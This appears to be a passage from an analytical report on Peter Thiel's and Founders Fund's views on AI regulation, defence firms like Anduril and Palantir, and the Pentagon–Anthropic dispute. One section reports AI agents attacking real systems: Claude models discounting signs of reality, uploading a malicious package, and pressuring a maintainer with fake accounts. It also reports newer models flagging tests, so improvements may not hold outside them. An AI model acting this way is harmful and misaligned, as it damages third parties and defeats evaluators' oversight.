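Several critics consider the conclusion too convenient. McKay lists Thiel's AI interests: the Founders Fund companies, Palantir, and a $418 million AI-focused portfolio at his hedge fund, Thiel Macro. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, calls Thiel's Antichrist a composite of everyone who would constrain his portfolio. He adds that the religious language prevents debate, since nobody can discuss the details of a carbon price with someone who regards it as spiritually treacherous. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, finds that Thiel's wealth and influence fit his own description of the Antichrist.

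Thiel's investments are a reason to check his claims, but they don't refute them. He was already warning of worldwide tyranny in 2008, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Lichtenberg's point about debate is more damaging, because it would hold even if Thiel owned nothing. In a 2025 interview quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Ross Douthat suggested that a ruler who used fear of technology to impose order might want the surveillance tools that Thiel's companies build. Thiel replied only that he obviously didn't think that was what he was doing.

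### Effective altruism and the pope

Thiel spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. In Nashville he said the movement's ideology had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". He objects on political grounds, because he thinks effective altruists would create a near-totalitarian world government to stop dangerous science. This describes what Yudkowsky's critics most fear from a ban better than it describes the movement, whose members disagree about whether to have one. Some effective altruists work at Anthropic, in which Founders Fund has invested.

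Thiel's quarrel with Pope Leo XIV concerns *Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope's first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, published in May 2026. It is about protecting the human person in the age of AI and warns of "new forms of dehumanization". *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that Thiel responded at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June by calling Leo an inadvertent "Chinese communist agent" for wanting AI regulated. He made a similar attack in Berlin on 24 September, according to *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* (Hale, 2026).

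In Nashville, Thiel claimed that Pope Leo needed a popular subject to distract from the church's child abuse scandals "and he found it in AI", according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026). He accused Barack Obama of the same opportunism. Thiel's representatives did not answer Politico's request for comment. The timing weakens his claim about the pope, because the Vatican launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, when few voters cared about the subject. Within days of his election in 2025, Leo gave AI as a reason for choosing his papal name.

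Some of the church's replies have been just as personal. Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, wrote an essay in March asking whether Thiel should be burned at the stake for heresy. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reported that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous" when he lectured there. Thiel and Sam Wolfe wrote about the episode in *The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay in First Things. The essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and the theologian Hans Küng, and it mentions AI once, among the dangers that young people fear. Lichtenberg nonetheless treats it as an attack on regulators.

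### Solana, Hereticon and California's two bills

Mike Solana, the firm's long-serving head of marketing, founded and edits Pirate Wires, an online publication consistently hostile to doomers. He also announced Hereticon, a Founders Fund conference, as an event for people banned from other conferences. The firm held it in Miami in 2022 and 2024. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Antics Continue* attributes to Hereticon the line that people who aren't trying to destroy the world may not be "trying hard enough". The line is a joke, and it shows the firm's taste for provocation more than its policy on AI.

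Pirate Wires had a more concrete effect in the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
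- hire an outside auditor every year;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

In July 2024 Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks had a financial interest in the bill. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and he had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and securing AI models. A law requiring audits could have brought it customers. This was a real conflict of interest, of the same kind that McKay and Lichtenberg see in Thiel. In response, Hendrycks gave up his shares, stayed on as an unpaid adviser, and challenged the bill's venture capital opponents to divest as well. Founders Fund has since bought much more AI stock.

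Founders Fund does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047. The venture firms campaigning against it were mainly Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The AI companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It does not require an audit or a shutdown mechanism, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not seem like a step towards world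 government, and OpenAI and Anthropic already published much of what it requires.

### The evidence from 2026

The dangers that SB 1047's supporters described in 2024 were mostly hypothetical. Since then, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models did this during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

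Part of the fault was human, since someone made the mistake and the models had instructions to attack. The UK AI Security Institute looked into this explanation after a Claude model in one of its tests sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

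These incidents did little damage, nothing close to human extinction, but they show that companies can lose control of their agents and that governments may hear about it late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A reporting law would directly address this delay, but SB 53 probably would not have covered the breach, because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured.

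The heads of the AI companies have also moved away from Thiel's position. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the development of new model capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Tuddenham reported that Altman and Musk publicly backed him. Founders Fund owns shares in all three men's companies. Their support for a slowdown weakens the simplest version of the conflict-of-interest charge, because the people with most at stake in those companies are asking for restraint. A sceptic could answer that a coordinated slowdown would benefit the leading companies by temporarily reducing the competition they face. Such a slowdown would also be the kind of worldwide coordination Thiel distrusts, though companies could begin it without new government powers.

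A slowdown or a law needs a way to decide which models it covers, and the usual one, a threshold for training compute, no longer works well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Both California bills set their threshold at 10^26. Under SB 53, Anthropic must still publish a safety framework if any of its models is above the threshold, but the duty to report on each new frontier model doesn't cover those below it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 has therefore turned out to be partly right. Lawmakers could instead use tests of what a model can do, but these are harder to write into a statute and easier for a company to dispute.

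### Thiel's associates in government

Three people with close ties to Thiel have shaped AI policy in Donald Trump's second term. Vice President JD Vance once worked at Thiel's investment firm Mithril Capital, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety. David Sacks, who worked with Thiel at PayPal and wrote a book with him in 1995, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Michael Kratsios, Thiel's former chief of staff, worked at Scale AI before becoming director of the White House science office.

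On taking office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sacks, Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio then produced the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which they told agencies to remove rules that slowed AI development. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a policy that Sacks had championed.

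All of this is close to what Thiel wants, but there is no public evidence that he or Founders Fund asked for any of it. Before the 2024 election, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order, and Andreessen Horowitz and several AI companies lobbied openly against state laws. The policy also differs from Thiel's views in places. For example, the Action Plan called for government testing of advanced models for national security risks. Congress has been less supportive than the administration. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Vance does not reliably represent the views of Thiel, his former patron, either. Thiel said in San Francisco that Vance was "too close to the Pope", and Hale noted that the vice president said nothing when Thiel attacked Pope Leo in Berlin a year later.

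## Military AI, surveillance and rivalry with China

The administration that Thiel's associates joined is also a large customer of companies that Founders Fund backs, buying weapons from Anduril and software from Palantir. Founders Fund began investing in defence when most of Silicon Valley avoided it. The firm thought a start-up could beat the established weapons makers by working under a different kind of contract.

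Traditional contractors often develop weapons under cost-plus contracts, in which the Pentagon repays their costs and adds a fee. Suppose both sides expect a missile to cost $100 million to develop and agree on a $10 million fee. If the work costs $150 million instead, the government pays $160 million and the contractor still earns its $10 million. The overrun may also raise the price of the next contract.

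Anduril usually pays for design work with its own money and sells the finished product at a fixed price. A company that spends $50 million designing a drone, builds each one for $60,000 and sells it for $100,000 recovers the design cost after 1,250 sales. It keeps any savings it makes in manufacturing, but it loses the whole $50 million if nobody buys the drone, a risk venture investors are used to taking.

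But cost-plus contracts exist because nobody can reliably price a weapon before designing it. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on a tanker aircraft that it agreed to develop for a fixed price. Anduril doesn't always follow its own model, since the US Air Force and the Australian navy have both paid it for development work.

### Anduril

Palmer Luckey, the creator of the Oculus virtual reality headset, met Trae Stephens in 2014 at a retreat that Founders Fund hosted on a Canadian island. The firm had invested in Oculus, and Thiel had recently persuaded Stephens to leave Palantir and become an investor. Stephens wanted to fund a defence start-up but struggled to find one. In 2017 he, Luckey and three others founded Anduril, and Founders Fund led its first funding round. Stephens is now Anduril's executive chairman as well as a partner at the firm, so he has a large personal stake in the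 debate over autonomous weapons.

Anduril's first product was a solar-powered surveillance tower for the Mexican border. The towers run on Lattice, the main software in almost everything the company sells. Lattice combines readings from cameras, radar and other sensors, uses AI to classify each object they detect, and puts the results on one map. In a 2020 Air Force exercise that simulated a Russian cruise missile attack, users could mark a missile as hostile, and Lattice then offered possible responses. The same software can direct drones and other machines, including those made by other manufacturers.

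Founders Fund kept investing in Anduril as its valuation rose. It co-led a $1.5 billion round in August 2024 at a valuation of $14 billion. In June 2025 it put $1 billion, its largest investment until then, into a $2.5 billion round at $30.5 billion. Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz led the next round, which raised $5 billion in May 2026 at $61 billion, so the 2025 investment had roughly doubled on paper within a year, before dilution. The $61 billion valuation is about 28 times Anduril's 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion, because investors are paying for business it has yet to win. Large established contractors usually trade at one to three times revenue.

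### Stephens's case for autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Many of Anduril's products have less autonomy than this. The operator of a Bolt-M, an explosive drone that fits in a backpack, chooses the target and the angle of attack, and the drone can do the rest alone.

Stephens has defended such weapons in interviews and in an essay on the ethics of investing in defence. His first argument is that large numbers of cheap, effective weapons help the United States and its allies deter an enemy from starting a war. Autonomy matters because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, making a drone that needs constant instructions useless.

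He combines this with just war theory, the tradition of Christian and legal thought about when and how people may fight. He discussed its roots in Saint Augustine in On With Kara Swisher's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023). The theory requires soldiers to attack only military targets and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A weapon that identifies its target more accurately makes both duties easier to meet. In a 2024 remark quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, Luckey made the same point more bluntly, asking where the moral high ground was in a landmine that cannot distinguish a school bus from a Russian tank.

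Autonomous weapons are easier to justify when compared with anti-personnel mines, which most countries have banned as indiscriminate, than with drones flown by human pilots. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that well-designed autonomous weapons can improve on present compliance with the laws of war, and that a ban would therefore be counterproductive. Better compliance is possible, since machines don't panic or take revenge, but it is a prediction that only tests can settle.

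Stephens told Swisher that Anduril's technology helps people make the right decisions and that a person should remain involved in, and accountable for, any decision that could kill someone. He also argues that rivals will build these weapons whatever the United States does, so not building them would only weaken the countries most likely to use them carefully.

Those two arguments conflict. If China fields weapons that react in a fraction of a second, an American commander who waits for a person to approve each shot may lose, so the argument about rivals becomes a reason to remove that person. Anduril's choice of customers also complicates the claim about careful countries. In November 2025 it formed an alliance with Edge Group, a state-owned weapons company in the United Arab Emirates, to produce autonomous systems.

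### Errors, escalation and responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon, because the programmer didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't predict the choice, and punishing a machine is meaningless. The political scientist Michael Horowitz considers the problem separately for munitions, platforms such as aircraft, and operational systems that help run a battle. Responsibility is clearest for a munition, because the person who fires a homing missile at least chooses where and when to fire it. It is least clear for software that coordinates many weapons at once, which is what Anduril wants Lattice to do.

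The human operators Stephens recommends do not solve the problem if they have no time to check the machine. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot missile, also from a system with human operators, killed a US Navy pilot.

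Speed could also start or widen a war. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the American policy institute RAND, describes a war game in which the United States, Japan and China all had autonomous forces. The speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game with invented rules is weak evidence, but there is no evidence from a real war between two such forces.

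Anduril's results are mixed. In early 2018 three of its towers on a Texas ranch helped border agents make 55 arrests in ten weeks, but there was no comparison to show how many arrests the agents would have made without the towers. Anduril delivered the first Ghost Shark, a large robotic submarine, to the Australian navy ahead of schedule in November 2025. Its Fury combat drone first flew on 31 October 2025, about two months after the rival aircraft from General Atomics.

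Anduril's failures are just as well documented. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running its Lattice software had stopped working during a US Navy exercise off California, and that sailors had warned that lives were at risk. A test of the company's Anvil interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril responded that it tests early and often, and that failures are part of that process.

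That is a reasonable defence of the Navy exercise and the fire, since the purpose of a test is to find faults. It works less well for Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones against an enemy skilled at jamming, which autonomy is supposed to help overcome. None of these incidents involved a weapon choosing the wrong person to kill, but they show that the products still fall some way short of the greater precision Stephens promises.

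### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. According to Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, campaigners first sought a total ban, then a ban on offensive weapons, and later a requirement for "meaningful human control". The last demand is close to what Stephens says he wants, so a treaty based on it would not necessarily threaten most of Anduril's business.

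At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating it within a year. The talks required consensus, and the attempt failed early on 21 November after Russia objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. The states agreed instead to spend two years drafting an instrument that may not be legally binding. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes Human Rights Watch calling the result "disappointing". The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November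 2026).

Luckey claimed in 2024 that America's adversaries were using the United Nations to trick Western countries into giving up AI weapons. Russia's conduct in Geneva is hard to reconcile with that claim, because a government running such a campaign would have welcomed the treaty. But the outcome supports Stephens's point about rivals. A ban that Russia refuses to join would restrain only Russia's opponents, and even a signatory's compliance would be hard to verify, since a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

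### Google and China

Rivalry with China is also central to Thiel's own politics. In July 2019 he told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that Google had made the "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military rather than the American one. He asked whether foreign spies had infiltrated the company's AI research, and he wanted the FBI and CIA to investigate. That research included DeepMind, a laboratory Founders Fund had once backed.

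Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military. President Trump promised to look into it, and within two weeks his Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said they had found no Google work with the Chinese government that raised concerns. Thiel had offered no evidence of espionage and had presented his most serious accusations as questions. He sat on the board of Facebook, one of Google's main competitors, and Palantir was competing for military AI work that Google had given up.

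Part of the complaint was accurate. Google opened an AI research centre in Beijing in 2017. The following year, after employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used image recognition to analyse drone footage. In a New York Times article in August 2019, Thiel argued that AI was above all a military technology and that Chinese law required companies to share research with the armed forces. If so, civilian research in Beijing could help the Chinese military even without a contract. That is a reason for companies to be cautious about where they do research, but it falls far short of treason. In February 2025 Google moved closer to Thiel's position on weapons by dropping its promise not to build AI for them.

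### Surveillance and the fear of centralised AI

Thiel made his best-known remark about AI and political power in a debate with the investor Reid Hoffman at Stanford in January 2018: "Crypto is libertarian, AI is communist." He meant that cryptocurrency lets people hold money without a central authority, while AI favours whoever has the most data, which may be a government that knows more about its citizens than they know about themselves. He also said that the Chinese Communist Party loved AI and hated cryptocurrency.

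The slogan draws on a serious idea from economists such as Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planning fails because no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. AI might partly remove that obstacle, and it certainly makes surveillance cheaper. But AI does not have to be centralised, since anyone with suitable hardware can now run capable models that their makers have published. Cryptocurrency is also open to surveillance, and governments routinely trace payments made with it.

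The remark is awkward for a co-founder of Palantir. Founders Fund and the CIA's venture fund were among the company's first institutional investors. Palantir's software links an organisation's separate databases, so a user can see all the records on one person, vehicle or address together. In 2023 the company launched its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects large language models to those records. A user asks a question in ordinary English, and the model searches the data the user is allowed to see and can propose an action for a person to approve. In the company's military demonstration, an operator asked about enemy forces nearby, sent a drone for a closer look and received three plans of attack.

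In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help choose whom to deport first, organise removals and track people leaving the country voluntarily. The investor Paul Graham accused Palantir of building the infrastructure of a police state. Ted Mabrey, a Palantir executive, answered that the company began working with ICE after a drug cartel murdered an ICE agent in 2011, and that it had promised many times not to help the government violate the Constitution.

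Palantir also argues that its customers own the data and decide how to use it, and that its software limits who can see each record and logs what users do. These controls can protect privacy better than a shared spreadsheet does, but they cannot shield people from the customer's own policies, because the customer sets the permissions and reads the logs.

Clearview AI raises the same issue, but Founders Fund has no part in it. In 2017 Thiel gave Clearview's founder $200,000 of his own money, which later became shares, and Thiel's spokesman said he had no other involvement. Clearview copied billions of photographs from websites without permission and used them to build a search engine that lets police identify people by their faces. In 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana because detectives there had relied on a Clearview match. Reid, who said he had never been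 to Louisiana, spent almost a week in jail.

Founders Fund has a possible and coherent answer to the charge that Thiel is inconsistent in attacking global AI regulation while funding weapons. Thiel fears a world government above all. On that view, arming the United States against China makes such a government less likely by keeping the world divided among competing powers. Refusing to sell to the US government also would not stop China from building the same tools.

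However, it covers only relations between states. East Germany, Thiel's example of a government nobody could leave, always had powerful rivals and still spied on its people thoroughly. Foreign competition does little to protect an immigrant in an ICE database or a man in a Georgia jail. They need courts, legislatures and suppliers that sometimes refuse, as one supplier did in 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

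Anthropic became the first major AI company to work on classified American military networks in late 2024, through a partnership that included Palantir. Its contracts prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

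Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the first measures against Anthropic. The military kept using Claude. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* notes that an American operation against Iran began the day after the ultimatum and depended heavily on Anthropic's technology.

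Founders Fund had invested in all the main parties. Twelve days before Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, Anthropic announced a funding round that Founders Fund co-led. The firm also owned shares in OpenAI, which took over the work, and in Anduril, whose founder wanted Anthropic punished. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Keith Rabois, a former Founders Fund partner, also publicly supported the military.

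Luckey gave the best argument for the Pentagon in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). If each supplier set its own limits, officers would have to check a planned operation against five companies' rules. He thought the chain of command should be responsible for the use of force, rather than a company. This argument is democratic as well as practical, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

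The practical part is weaker than it looks. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also ruled out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon accepted it. Luckey himself thought someone more tactful might have obtained similar terms. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that defence officials called Anthropic's exceptions unnecessary because the uses were already illegal. That is wrong for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive does not ban them but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a senior review, so Anthropic's limit would have prevented something American policy allows.

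The company also said that its reason was AI's reliability, which was not yet good enough for safe use in such weapons, rather than a general objection to them. Anduril's test results do not suggest that this was overcautious.

Two courts reached different conclusions because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with it. She wrote that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude, which *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats as the ruling's central point.

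On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but Lin's order stops it from cutting Anthropic off from the rest of the government and from contractors' other business. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in sales, but it still went public in November.

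Founders Fund does not appear to have commented on Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon. Its silence is weak evidence of its opinion, because most of Anthropic's large investors were also quiet, and one told Albergotti that the company had asked for silence. In *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) found smaller shareholders divided. The financial risk to Founders Fund was limited, since business that Anthropic lost could go to OpenAI.

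The government demanded fewer limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and penalised Anthropic for refusing. Anyone who believed that AI tends to give the state too much power should have found this an easy case. Luckey answers that power over the military would otherwise pass to a few executives. That danger is real, and it justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin allowed, but not trying to stop Anthropic's customers from dealing with the company.

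The precedent could eventually affect the firm's defence contractors, Anduril and Palantir, which a future administration may like less than this one does. In October, 17 former officials from both parties told the appeals court that its decision would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse (2026) judged that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*
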